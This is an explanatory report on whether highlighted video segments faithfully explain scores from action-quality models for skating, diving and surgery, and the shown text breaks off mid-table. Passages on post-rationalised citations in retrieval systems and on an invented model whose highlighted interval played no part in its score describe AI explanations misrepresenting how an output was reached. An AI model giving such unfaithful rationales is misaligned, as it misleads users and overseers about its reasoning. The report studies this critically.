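# Video segments as explanations of a model's score

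## What does it mean for a stretch of video to explain a score?

Action quality assessment is the task of predicting from video how well someone performed an action, usually as a number. The performer may be a diver, a figure skater, a surgeon or a patient doing physiotherapy, and the number stands in for a judge's or clinician's verdict. *A Decade of Action Quality Assessment* (Yin, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) surveys close to two hundred papers on the task. Most of the systems return only a score, but some also mark a stretch of the video as the reason for it.

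*IRIS* (Matsuyama, Kawaguchi and Lim, 2023) predicts the judges' score for a figure skating programme from a video about three minutes long. It shows the total in the corner of a video player. A coloured band over the seek bar divides the programme into jumps, spins, step sequences and transitions, and a table beside it lists the points for each element. A skater who sees a deduction for a jump can drag the seek bar to that jump's section of the band and watch it again.

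The coloured stretch may mean that something happened there that a judge would mark down, or that the model gave a lower score because of what it computed from those seconds. The stretch explains the score only if the second reading is true, and that reading can be false even when the first is true.

An interval is the time between two points in a video, and a segment is the video within that interval. A claimed interval is one that a model, or a method for explaining the model, presents as the basis for the model's score or answer.

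### From frames to a score

A three-minute programme at 30 frames per second contains more than 5,000 still images, and models rarely process them one at a time. In the simplest method, which Parmar and Morris (2016) used for diving, vault and figure skating in *Learning To Score Olympic Events*, the video is cut into clips of 16 frames and each clip is run through a neural network already trained to recognise actions. This produces one vector per clip, a long list of numbers that summarises what is visible and how it moves. A dive of 145 frames gives nine vectors. Matsuyama and colleagues also use clips of 16 frames, each covering 0.534 seconds of skating, and allow up to 356 clips per video. Other systems use longer clips; *FineSkiing* (2025) gives 32 frames as a typical length. Because the cuts are evenly spaced, they seldom line up with the start of a jump or the end of a spin.

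The vectors then have to become one number. Parmar and Morris tried averaging them and passing the average to a regression, a formula fitted to the judges' scores. They also tried feeding the vectors in order to an LSTM, a network that carries a running summary from each clip to the next. Averaging worked better. On their larger diving set, its predicted scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the judges' scores, compared with 0.66 for the best version with an LSTM. This is a little odd, because an average ignores the order of events, so rearranging a dive's clips would not change its predicted score.

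How the vectors combine decides whether a single clip even has a share of the score. Take the simplest case, in which the model averages N clip vectors v₁, …, v_N and the last step is a weighted sum with weights w and a constant b:

score = b + w · (v₁ + … + v_N)/N = b + (w · v₁)/N + … + (w · v_N)/N

Here every clip contributes its own term, so we can rank the clips by how much each one added. We can't do this with an LSTM, because the effect of the ninth clip depends on the eight before it. Many newer networks go further and mix the clip vectors with one another before computing the score, so the vector for second 20 may contain information from the whole routine. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suspect the same kind of mixing when attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much each part of the input counts, are poor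 explanations.

Training adjusts the model until its scores come close to the judges' scores. If those scores are the only labels, they don't identify which moments the judges had in mind. Yin and colleagues warn that a fitted model may pick up shortcut correlations. For example, if the stronger skaters in the training videos also skated in larger arenas, the size of the arena would help predict the score.

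### Where a claimed interval comes from

Some models, including IRIS, build the intervals into the scoring. *Learning Long-Range Action Representation by Two-Stream Mamba Pyramid Network for Figure Skating* (Wang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) presents a network trained to output a start, an end, a class and a score for every technical element. This matches how figure skating is judged, where the technical score is the sum of the element scores.

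In other systems, the interval comes from inspecting a model that has scored the whole video. The surgical system SAIS, examined in *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023), rates a surgeon's skill and gives every frame an attention score. The frames with the highest attention scores serve as the explanation.

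A video-language model takes video and text as input and outputs text, so it can output the interval directly. *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* (Shu, De Min and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about a video and identify the seconds that support the answer. Some do this in a single pass over the video, while others replay the identified stretch before answering.

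On a screen, all of these can look the same.

### Plausible, faithful, post-rationalised

One of SAIS's ratings is for how a surgeon handles the needle during suturing, and three or more grasps count as low skill. *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* presents a low-skill video in which the frames with the most attention are those where both robotic arms hold the needle at once. The highlight is persuasive because a surgical instructor would look at the same frames.

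Two standard terms for judging explanations come from research on text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be one without the other. Suppose a skating model takes points off because a camera operator's shadow crosses the ice, and it marks the shadow as the reason. That explanation is faithful but quite implausible, and it is valuable because it exposes a fault in the model.

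Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They extend this point to human labels, which are the usual standard for evaluating explanations of video. Kiyasseh and colleagues had two trained raters mark the seconds of each low-skill video that justified the rating, which we call annotated intervals, then measured how well SAIS's highlights matched them. Kiyasseh and colleagues call highlights "reliable" when they agree with the raters, but in this report's terms such agreement measures plausibility. It helps trainees see where the fault was, but doesn't show what the skill rating depended on.

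Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a criminal court judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing reason that played no part in the prediction. They argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs to be tested. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because an explanation always simplifies and some input will always expose a gap between the explanation and the model.

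A more specific way for an explanation to go wrong is post-rationalisation. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied systems that retrieve documents, write an answer and cite the documents. They use the term for a citation that the model attaches to an answer it already had from its training. For example, a system asked for the capital of Germany prints "Berlin" and cites a document that says so, and its output is the same whether or not the answer came from that document. A post-rationalised video interval is one chosen to fit a judgement that the model reached on other grounds, so it will tend to be plausible.

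This habit can be measured in text systems. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) copied four words from each sentence that a model had written with a citation into a passage the model had not cited, then ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the edit, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. Between 9 and 15 per cent of citations moved to the edited passage on questions based on Wikipedia, compared with about 3 per cent on questions based on web pages. The experiment shows that matching words can cause a model to cite a passage. It is weaker evidence about the original citations, some of which may have pointed to the passage that supplied the answer.

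### Overlap with a human label

The usual measure of agreement between a claimed and an annotated interval is their overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the time the two intervals share divided by the time they cover together. Suppose the model's claimed interval is seconds 20 to 30 and the labellers marked seconds 22 to 32. They share the 8 seconds from 22 to 30 and together cover the 12 seconds from 20 to 32, so the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67.

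Benchmarks often set a minimum for this overlap. In video temporal grounding, where a model must return the interval in which a described event happens, an interval counts as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5. Jin, Zhao and colleagues follow this rule in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (2026). For two ten-second intervals, it allows a shift of up to 3.3 seconds. It also penalises intervals that are too long, since a model that returns a whole minute containing a ten-second event gets 0.17. Human labellers do not agree perfectly either, and Kiyasseh and colleagues stopped training their raters once the overlap between them passed 0.80.

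This calculation does not use the model's score. As Shu and colleagues point out for question answering, accuracy is used to evaluate the answer and overlap to evaluate the interval, but neither measures the connection between the two.

### Necessary and sufficient

A segment can explain a score by being necessary or sufficient for it. Let f(x) be the model's score for the full video x, f(x without S) its score after segment S is removed, and f(S) its score for S alone. S is necessary if removing it changes the score, and the size of f(x) − f(x without S) shows by how much. S is sufficient if the model gives the same score from S alone, which we can check by comparing f(S) with f(x). DeYoung and colleagues proposed measures of both kinds for text, which they called comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

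For scored video, the idea of necessity goes back to *Assessing the Quality of Actions* (Pirsiavash, Vondrick and Torralba, 2014), which defined a segment's impact as how much the score would change without it. Their model used the positions of the performer's joints, so they could remove a segment and fill the gap with the most likely movement. In one skating routine they plotted, impact peaked at jumps and twists and fell close to zero when the skater stood upright or was between manoeuvres. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one routine and one rather simple model.

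Sufficiency is a poor test of whether a clip explains the score of a whole performance. Parmar and Morris describe a diver who is perfect through the air and then enters the water at an angle with a large splash. A clip of the flight alone would earn a perfect mark, and a clip of the entry would leave out everything the diver did well, so the entry is necessary to the score but not sufficient for it. Sufficiency suits narrower judgements better. Three grasps of a needle are enough for a rating of low skill in needle handling, whatever else the video contains. A few seconds may also be enough to answer a question such as what someone picked up, and Shu and colleagues require a span to be both sufficient and necessary to count as evidence for an answer.

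A segment can also be sufficient without being necessary. If a broadcast shows a fall and then repeats it in slow motion, either showing could be enough to lower the score, so removing one may change nothing. Jin and colleagues make the same distinction for temporal grounding. In one of their queries, the task is to find when a person is fixing a doorknob, which the annotation places between 13.2 and 23.7 seconds. Those frames may be enough for a model to find the right interval, but its confidence in that interval might not drop much if they were blacked out, because something else may lead it to the same answer.

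When a display marks a stretch of a skater's routine as having lowered the score, it implies that the stretch was necessary for that score. The claim is also implicitly comparative, because removing any ten seconds is likely to change the score a little. Removing the marked ten seconds should change it more than removing any other ten would.

### Two models with the same explanation

In an invented example, models A and B each give a 60-second skating routine a score of 7.0. The skater stumbles once, the video contains no replay, and labellers have marked seconds 22 to 32. Both models output seconds 20 to 30 as the reason for the score. Someone then removes ten seconds at a time and reruns both models.

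| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the full routine | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Claimed interval | 20 to 30 s | 20 to 30 s |
| Overlap with the annotated interval | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Change in score without seconds 20 to 30 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Change in score without any other ten seconds | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |

The explanations are identical, and a coach would find them equally plausible, but only A's is faithful. Removing the claimed segment changes A's score about fourteen times as much as removing any other ten seconds, while for B it has no more effect than removing any other ten seconds. The first three rows of the table, which show everything a user would normally see plus the usual comparison with human labels, do not distinguish the models.

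According to Jacovi and Goldberg, existing tests of faithfulness assume, among other things, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A and B fit this assumption. They agree on the intact routine but disagree once the stumble is removed, which is why the tests edit the video and make the same edit elsewhere as a control.

B could work in several ways. It might compute 7.0 from the skater's speed and posture over the whole minute and then mark whichever ten seconds look most like a fault, so that the interval is a rationalisation added after the score. Or it might have a separate stumble detector whose output never enters the score. Either way, the stumble was real. A skater who practises that landing because B marked it may well improve, but B's score for the next attempt would probably hardly change.

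## How can a score be built up from segments?

Figure skating scores are convenient to tie to intervals because the official score is already a sum, and many of its terms belong to particular moments. Each element, such as a jump or a spin, has a base value for its difficulty and a grade of execution, which adds or subtracts points for how well the skater performed it. The base values and grades of all the elements add up to the technical score. Judges also mark programme components, such as skating skills and interpretation of the music, over the whole performance. The total is the technical score plus the components, minus any deductions.

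Two groups of officials produce these numbers. According to *Taste or Strategy?* (2026), a study of bias in skating judging, a technical panel sets the base value by identifying each element during the performance and, where necessary, its level of difficulty. A separate panel of judges grades the execution in whole numbers, from −3 to +3 until the 2018/19 season and from −5 to +5 since then. IRIS estimates the judges' part of the score from the video and takes the technical panel's part from the official score sheet.

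### From video to total

Matsuyama and colleagues built IRIS from the videos and score sheets of 150 short programmes skated at championships between 2008 and 2014. They trained it on 120 programmes chosen at random and kept the other 30 for testing. A short programme has seven elements. The researchers marked by hand when each one began and ended, with advice from practising skaters, and sorted them into jumps, spins and step sequences. Everything in between counted as a transition.

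A second network, a temporal convolutional network, combines each clip vector from the first network with those around it, over both short and long stretches, and labels every clip with one of the four types. It tends to produce too many segments, so a single spin might come out as a spin, a transition and another spin. A penalty during training discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring clips, and the score sheet helps to correct the remaining errors. If the sheet lists three jumps, IRIS keeps the three longest stretches labelled "jump" and relabels any others as transitions, so it could keep a long false jump and discard a short real one.

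IRIS then cuts the sequence of vectors at the boundaries it has found. For each element, a third network receives the vectors from that segment alone, together with the element's label from the score sheet, and predicts the grade of execution. IRIS adds this grade to the base value on the sheet. One more network uses the vectors from the whole video to predict the five programme components. The total is a plain sum:

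total = (B₁ + g₁) + (B₂ + g₂) + … + (B₇ + g₇) + P

Here B₁ is the base value of the first element, g₁ is its predicted grade, and P is the points for the programme components. The sum has no term for deductions. Transitions have no grades either, so what a skater does between elements can affect the total only through P or by shifting an element's boundaries.

### One skater's score sheet

To illustrate the rubric, Matsuyama and colleagues reproduce the official sheet for the Swedish skater Viktoria Helgesson's short programme at the 2014 European Championships.

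| Element | Base value | Grade of execution | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple toe loop | 4.10 | −1.30 | 2.80 |
| Triple loop and double toe loop | 6.40 | +0.20 | 6.60 |
| Layback spin | 2.40 | +0.50 | 2.90 |
| Double Axel | 3.63 | +0.71 | 4.34 |
| Flying sit spin | 2.30 | −0.51 | 1.79 |
| Combination spin with change of foot | 3.50 | −0.04 | 3.46 |
| Step sequence | 3.90 | +0.70 | 4.60 |
| Technical score | 26.23 | +0.26 | 26.49 |

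Nine judges gave the opening triple toe loop marks between −3 and 0. Without one highest and one lowest mark, the average was −1.86, which the rules of the time converted into a loss of 1.30 points. The programme components came to 26.06 and there were no deductions, so the total was 52.55.

Base values make up 49.9 per cent of this total, programme components 49.6 per cent and grades the remaining half a per cent. That last figure understates the effect of the grades a little, because gains and losses cancel. Ignoring the signs, the seven grades moved 3.96 points, or 7.5 per cent of the total. In a competition, differences between skaters also matter more than shares of a total, and two skaters credited with the same elements may have nearly the same base values. Still, if IRIS put a coloured band over the triple toe loop and 2.80 points beside it, the base value of 4.10 would come from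 the sheet, and the video inside the band could account only for the 1.30 points taken off.

The base values depend on what the skater does on the ice. Matsuyama and colleagues describe the sequence of elements as known in advance, assuming that the skater keeps to the plan. But they took the sequence from published results, which list the elements as executed and include the technical panel's calls. The sheet's code for the flying sit spin, for example, ends in a 2, the level of difficulty that the panel gave it. If a skater plans a triple jump and manages only two rotations, the base value falls. IRIS would get this loss right, and its band would cover the right seconds, but the information would have come from an official and not from those seconds of video. A skater who films a practice run therefore can't get a score from IRIS until someone supplies the elements and their levels.

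### How much the segments helped

Matsuyama and colleagues trained versions of IRIS with some of the parts missing and compared their predictions with the judges' scores. A version that predicted only the total reached a rank correlation of 0.347 on the 30 test videos. The versions that predicted points for each element and component did better:

| Version of IRIS | Rank correlation, technical score | Rank correlation, total |
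|---|---|---|
| Full points for each element, no segments | 0.428 | 0.428 |
| Full points for each element, with segments | 0.681 | 0.617 |
| Known base values plus predicted grades, no segments | 0.863 | 0.802 |
| Known base values plus predicted grades, with segments | 0.880 | 0.829 |

When the model has to work out the full value of each element, adding segments raises the correlation between predicted and actual totals by 0.189. Giving the model the base values without segments raises it by 0.374, and then adding segments raises it by only another 0.027. On a second measure, Pearson correlation, which reflects how closely the predicted and actual totals follow a straight line, the two versions with base values tie at 0.831. With 30 test videos, a correlation of 0.829 is compatible with a true value between roughly 0.67 and 0.92, so the 0.027 improvement could easily be chance.

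This pattern may arise because a segment mainly helps the model recognise the element and therefore roughly what it is worth, which is information the base value already contains. Known base values also seem to explain most of IRIS's lead over earlier systems. IRIS with segments but without known base values reaches a correlation of 0.617, while the best earlier system had a published correlation of 0.615.

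The comparison lacks a version that uses the base values and sets every grade to zero. Without it, we can't tell how well IRIS grades the execution of an element, which is the only part of the technical score that it predicts from video. Much of the high technical correlation of 0.880 may come from adding up the base values on the sheet.

None of this counts against IRIS's intervals as explanations, because a segment can add little to accuracy and still be what the grade came from.

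### What the sum guarantees

Once IRIS has set the boundaries, an element's grade can depend only on the segment and the element's label, because the network that predicts the grade receives no other input. IRIS therefore cannot mark a stumble but base the grade on the skater's speed over the whole minute. This follows from how the networks are connected, so no experiment is needed to show it.

The network that draws the segment boundaries uses the whole programme, and because only the longest stretches are kept, whether a segment is kept depends on the others of its type. An edit to a later spin could therefore shift or remove an earlier spin's segment and change its grade, even though the grading network never received the edited frames.

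The guarantee also doesn't cover the programme components, which were almost half of Helgesson's total. The network that predicts them uses every frame, including those inside the elements. A bad landing might lower the mark for performance as well as the grade for the jump, but IRIS shows only the lower grade as belonging to the jump. Deleting the jump from the video could therefore change the total by more or less than the value in the jump's row of the table.

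A segment's grade doesn't show what in the segment caused it. A loss of 1.30 points might reflect a poor landing, but it might also reflect the length of the segment, the rink or the skater's costume. For example, in *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?*, Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues (2026) tested general video-language models on grading single skating elements from short clips. Scoreboards in the footage displayed the true grade, so the researchers masked them before testing. A model trained on unmasked clips could learn to read the grade off the screen instead of judging the skating, even though each grade would still depend only on its own segment.

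With the scoreboards masked, the models' grades for 500 elements had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the judges' grades. The models had clips of the right element but no special training for the task, so having the right segment is not enough. Training on the task helps. In *X-AQA*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a fairly small model on examples from sport, fitness, rehabilitation and other skills, also with skating scoreboards masked. On new videos from the same sources, it reached 0.607 across all the scoring tasks, compared with 0.465 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

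The segment boundaries may also be wrong. Matsuyama and colleagues measured their accuracy with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the time that two intervals share, divided by the sum of their lengths. IRIS scored 0.79, or an overlap (IoU) of about 0.65. For two ten-second intervals, that means a shift of 2.1 seconds. This hardly matters for a long step sequence, but a similar shift could cut the landing off a jump. The grade would then be faithful to a segment that lacks the part of the jump a judge cares about most. Some of the skaters the researchers interviewed noticed that spins seemed to start or end too early. Errors in the technical score were smaller in videos with more accurate boundaries, although videos that are hard to segment may also be hard to score for other reasons.

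### Dives compared step by step

Diving judges mark the dive as a whole, so there are no official points for the take-off, the flight or the entry. A system that divides the score among these steps has to learn how to divide it from the total scores.

Xu, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *FineDiving*, collected 3,000 dives and had annotators with knowledge of the sport label the steps and the frames at which they start. Their model compares each new dive with a reference dive of the same type whose score is known. It finds two transitions in each dive, which gives three steps, and matches take-off with take-off, flight with flight and entry with entry. A network predicts a difference for each pair. The model averages the three differences and adds the result to the reference score:

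predicted score = reference score + (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/3

Suppose the reference dive scored 80 and the differences are −3 for the take-off, 0 for the flight and −9 for the entry. Their average is −4, so the model predicts 76. The model repeats this with ten reference dives and averages the predictions.

These differences may not show where the diver lost points, because differences of −4, −4 and −4 would also give 76. The training labels contain the boundaries of the steps and the score of the whole dive, but no scores for the steps. Over a couple of thousand dives, the model can still learn something about how to divide the lost points among the steps, because some divers take off well and enter the water badly while others do the reverse. It can learn much less from total scores when the quality of the steps rises and falls together, as it often will because some divers are better than others.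 IRIS has an advantage because skating judges publish a grade for every element, and the model can learn from each one.

The step-by-step comparison improves accuracy. The rank correlation with the judges' scores was 0.858 for a model that used the whole dive at once, 0.879 after the addition of a component that finds the steps, and 0.920 for the full method. When Xu and colleagues replaced the predicted step boundaries with the annotators', the correlation rose only to 0.931. Yet the predicted boundaries were fairly imprecise, meeting an overlap threshold of 0.5 in 82.5 per cent of cases but 0.75 in only 34.3 per cent. Because a model can predict scores well with imprecise boundaries, accurate scores are weak evidence that its boundaries are accurate.

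Labelling the steps of 3,000 dives took about 120 hours. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Action Quality Assessment with Temporal Parsing Transformer*, avoid this work with a model that finds the parts of an action without labels for them. It learns a fixed number of patterns and calculates how strongly each pattern attends to each of 20 short clips. If a pattern gives the clips weights α₁ to α₂₀, which add up to 1, its centre in time is

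centre = 1·α₁ + 2·α₂ + … + 20·α₂₀

Training penalises the model when the patterns' centres are out of order or too close together, which pushes the first pattern towards an earlier part of the dive than the second. Another penalty applies when a pattern puts weight on clips far from its centre. On a diving dataset, the patterns alone raised the rank correlation from 0.950 to 0.952, and adding the two penalties raised it to 0.961.

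This model also compares each part with the same part of a reference performance, but it averages the resulting vectors before predicting a difference in score, so a display would have no separate number to show for the entry. The parts also have no names, and the only evidence that they correspond to recognisable phases is example frames that look sensible. The patterns also exchange information inside the network, so the parts are not strictly separate.

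*RICA2* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2024) keeps the structure of a rubric but makes a similar tradeoff. It represents the rubric as a graph in which steps lead to stages and stages lead to the final score. Each step has a vector instead of a readable subscore, so the model can learn from datasets that contain only final scores, which IRIS cannot do. However, a diver can't read the vectors as points won or lost.

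### Rules in place of learned scores

Another way to get a readable sum is to write the scoring rules by hand. *Hierarchical NeuroSymbolic Approach for Comprehensive and Explainable Action Quality Assessment* (Okamoto and Parmar, 2024) does this for platform diving. The system uses neural networks only to find the platform, the splash and the positions of the diver's joints. Short programs do the rest, following rules from the official course for diving judges in the United States. One program, for example, counts somersaults by counting the half turns of a line from the diver's pelvis to the chest. Other programs divide the dive into take-off, somersault, twist and entry. The take-off ends when the diver has moved a set distance beyond the platform.

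The system then measures up to nine aspects of the dive, including the height of the jump, the gap between the feet and the size of the splash. It converts each measurement into a percentile among the platform dives in the dataset. If the diver's feet were closer together than in 80 per cent of those dives, that aspect gets 80. The overall score is the average of these percentiles, and the system produces a written report with the measurements and the frames they are based on.

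Yin and colleagues point out that rules of this kind make it possible to trace how each feature affected the score. This guarantee is stronger than IRIS's because it extends inside the segment, so a deduction can be attributed to a leg angle in particular frames and not only to a jump. The system's boundaries are also better than those of Xu and colleagues' model on the same dataset, with 77.2 per cent meeting the 0.75 overlap threshold, compared with 34.3 per cent.

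However, the tracing starts from the joint positions, and the network that estimates them has trouble with motion blur and with divers who are halfway underwater. A wrong position leads to a wrong angle and then to a wrong score, but the error is easy to find because anyone can compare the estimated pose with the frame.

Okamoto and Parmar asked six judges, divers and coaches to review 50 dives. They did not compare the system's scores with those of competition judges, because they believe that judges give the entry into the water too much weight. The experts agreed with the system's overall score 92.5 per cent of the time and preferred its output to a neural network's score in 96.1 per cent of comparisons. The second result is hard to interpret, because the neural network gave only a number, while the rule-based system gave a detailed report.

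For one dive with a loose take-off and flight but an excellent entry, the neural network gave 9.7 and the rules gave 5.7. Okamoto and Parmar conclude that the network based its score only on the entry. That is plausible, but they infer it from looking at the dive. Removing the entry and scoring the dive again would test this more directly.

Because the rules weight nine aspects equally, the worst possible splash can lower a score by only a ninth of the scale. One dive with the lowest possible mark for splash and 1.3 out of 10 for verticality still received 6.4 overall, while the neural network gave it 3.4. The explanation of the 6.4 is completely faithful, but a diving judge might still reject the score. Teng (2026), in *Latent Visual Diffusion Reasoning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, objects that both this system and IRIS depend on rules defined by people and fail to learn from data. The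 objection fits Okamoto and Parmar's scoring rules quite well but goes too far for IRIS, which learns its boundaries, grades and programme components from examples and takes only the structure of the sum from the rubric.

### Without the score sheet

*HieroAction* (2025) presents a video-language model that writes a label, a score and an explanation for each part of an action. That format doesn't guarantee that each part's score comes from the video of that part. A score can also be the sum of readable parts that are criteria rather than time intervals. Ding and colleagues describe a gymnastics system, FineGrade, that predicts separate scores for difficulty and execution and adds them, as the sport's rules require.

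The closest successor to IRIS is the skating network of Wang and colleagues, which does not need base values from a score sheet. It was trained on 1,167 performances with times and scores for every element. For a new short programme, it adds up the predicted scores of the seven elements it recognises with most confidence, and for a free skate it uses twelve. The rank correlation with the judges' technical scores was 0.75 for short programmes and 0.80 for free skates. The version of IRIS with segments but no known base values reached 0.681, although on different videos.

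For this network, identifying an element seems to matter more than locating it exactly. When Wang and colleagues sorted the elements into four categories instead of 22, the network located them more reliably. Average precision rose from 81.0 to 92.5, counting an interval as correct at an overlap of 0.5. But the correlation for the technical score fell from 0.77 to 0.73. This fits the results for IRIS, where known base values helped more than segments.

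Wang and colleagues' network could fill in the same display as IRIS. However, IRIS cuts out a segment and then grades it, while this network predicts an element's interval and score in parallel, from vectors that already combine information from across the programme. The interval is not an input to the score, so moving the interval's start by three seconds would not change the element's points. In practice, a jump's score may depend mostly on the seconds around the jump, but the network's design does not ensure this.

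## Can the decisive segments be read off a model that scores the whole video?

Many scoring networks condense the whole video into one vector and compute the score from that, without scoring individual segments. To find out which segments mattered, people either inspect the network's intermediate values or alter the video and see how the score changes. Inspection takes much less computation, and people most often inspect attention weights.

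### A weighted average of clips

Zeng, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Dynamic-static Context-aware Attention Network for Action Assessment in Long Videos*, objected that earlier models treated every part of a long routine as equally important. Their model scores skating and rhythmic gymnastics, and it learns a weight for each clip. A small network looks at a clip's vector and outputs the weight, and the model predicts the score from the weighted sum of the vectors. This is called attention pooling. In the standard form, which Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe for text, the small network gives clip i a number eᵢ, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into weights:

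αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e_N))

pooled vector = α₁v₁ + … + α_N v_N

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Plain averaging is the special case in which they are all equal.

It is tempting to colour a seek bar by these weights, but a high weight need not mean a large effect. Suppose the last step is again a weighted sum of the pooled vector plus a constant, and let uᵢ be the score the model would give to clip i alone. Because the weights add up to 1, the score for the whole video is α₁u₁ + … + α_N u_N. If we remove clip i and softmax shares its weight among the others, then

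score − score without clip i = αᵢ(uᵢ − score) / (1 − αᵢ)

So the effect also depends on how far the clip's own score is from the overall score. Here is an invented video with three clips and a score of 7.0:

| Clip | Weight | Score for the clip alone | Score of the video without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 6.57 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 7.33 |

Removing clip 1, which gets most of the attention, does not change the score. The score drops only when clip 3 is removed, even though that clip gets the least attention.

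The calculation also assumes that each vector describes only its own clip. For each clip, Zeng and colleagues' model first gathers information from all the others and appends it to the clip's own vector before computing the weight. A high weight on second 20 might therefore reflect a dropped ribbon at second 50.

### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace tested attention in text models, most of which read a passage word by word in both directions, so that each word's vector also contains information about the words around it. They removed one word at a time, measured how much the output changed, and used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting ranking of words with the ranking by attention. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau was about 0.3 for film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 for newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball. In simpler models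 that don't mix information between words, it was about 0.375 higher on average.

In another experiment, Jain and Wallace replaced a trained model's attention weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but they found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same output. Even shuffling the weights at random hardly changed the output. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

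Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the word-removal results but reject the argument from replaced weights. The component that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model, so weights substituted by hand don't belong to any trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that attention might be one valid explanation without being the only one. A film review of average length has 179 words, and a classifier that reduces them to one number can reach it through many different weightings.

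They then ran their own tests. On two news datasets, models that weighted all words equally did almost as well as models with learned weights, so attention there could hardly explain anything. When they trained eight copies of a model from different random starting points, the attention patterns were fairly stable for short film reviews but varied a lot for some hospital notes. They also gave a trained model's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.905 with those weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend to different words. On notes about anaemia, however, those last weights worked just as well as the originals.

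So attention weights often indicate which words are useful for a task. But a word that is useful to a second model may have little effect on the output of the first, and a coloured band on a video is meant to show what affected the first model's output. The finding that both sides accept is more relevant here. In models that mix their inputs, ranking the inputs by attention gives quite different results from ranking them by the effect of removing them. The exact correlations may not carry over from these text models to video, but video models also mix their inputs.

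### Highlights for surgeons

Kiyasseh and colleagues measured how well attention matches human judgement in videos of robot-assisted prostate removal. In one step of this operation, the surgeon joins the bladder to the urethra with up to 24 stitches. SAIS rates two parts of each stitch, needle handling and needle driving, as low or high skill from samples of about 20 to 30 seconds. In needle handling, repeated grasps count against the surgeon. Needle driving, or pushing the needle through tissue, is low skill if the surgeon makes four or more adjustments or backs the needle out completely.

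SAIS is a transformer, a network whose layers combine information from all the frames. An additional vector summarizes the frames, and SAIS computes the rating from it. The highlights show the attention weight this vector gives each frame in the last layer. Kiyasseh and colleagues chose that layer because they expected it to be the most closely tied to the rating, but the earlier layers have already mixed information from different frames.

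They compared the highlights with the raters' marks at every possible threshold. Precision is the share of highlighted frames that the raters had marked, and recall is the share of marked frames that SAIS highlighted. The area under the precision-recall curve, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.488 for needle handling and 0.428 for needle driving. The raters marked about 30 per cent of a typical sample, so a random ranking would have a precision of about 0.30 at any threshold, and so roughly the same area. The highlights are clearly better than chance but far from matching the raters' marks.

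Kiyasseh and colleagues trained SAIS only on videos from the University of Southern California (USC), yet its highlights for needle handling agreed with raters better at two other hospitals than at USC. The area was 0.629 at St. Antonius Hospital in Germany and 0.551 at Houston Methodist Hospital. They suggest that USC has more novices and therefore more varied technique. The share of frames that raters marked could also explain some of the difference, because a random ranking scores higher where raters mark more frames.

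Agreement also differed between groups of surgeons, which Kiyasseh and colleagues call explanation bias. For needle handling at USC, the area was about 0.54 for operations on smaller prostates and 0.47 for larger ones. St. Antonius showed no gap, and in Houston the area was lower for smaller prostates (0.58) than for larger ones (0.63). Among medical students practising on a gel model, the highlights were less reliable for men. If trainees use the highlights as feedback, some groups will get worse feedback than others, though nobody has yet shown that this slows their learning.

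Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) report in *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* that SAIS's ratings were also more accurate for some surgeons than for others. When SAIS rated needle handling at USC as low skill, it was right about 71 per cent of the time for surgeons with up to 100 robotic operations behind them and 75 per cent for more experienced ones. For needle driving, it was right more often for the less experienced surgeons, at 85 per cent against 75. The researchers suspected that SAIS might be relying on irrelevant frames and tried to direct it to the relevant ones.

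### Teaching the model where to point

Their method is called TWIX, short for "training with explanations". It adds a second output to SAIS that looks at the vector for each frame and predicts whether the raters marked that frame. If yₜ is 1 for a marked frame and 0 for an unmarked one, and ŷₜ is the prediction, the standard cross-entropy loss for this task is

importance loss = −Σₜ [yₜ log ŷₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − ŷₜ)]

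The importance loss is large when the output is confidently wrong. In the formula that Kiyasseh and colleagues print, yₜ and 1 − yₜ are swapped, which would train SAIS to highlight the frames that raters left unmarked. This is presumably a misprint, since agreement with the raters went up. Training minimises the sum of the importance loss and the skill-rating loss, but includes the importance loss only for low-skill samples, because the raters marked frames only in those.

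For needle handling, TWIX's own output agreed with the raters better than attention did, and the attention weights improved as well:

| Hospital | Attention before TWIX | Attention after TWIX | TWIX output |
|---|---|---|---|
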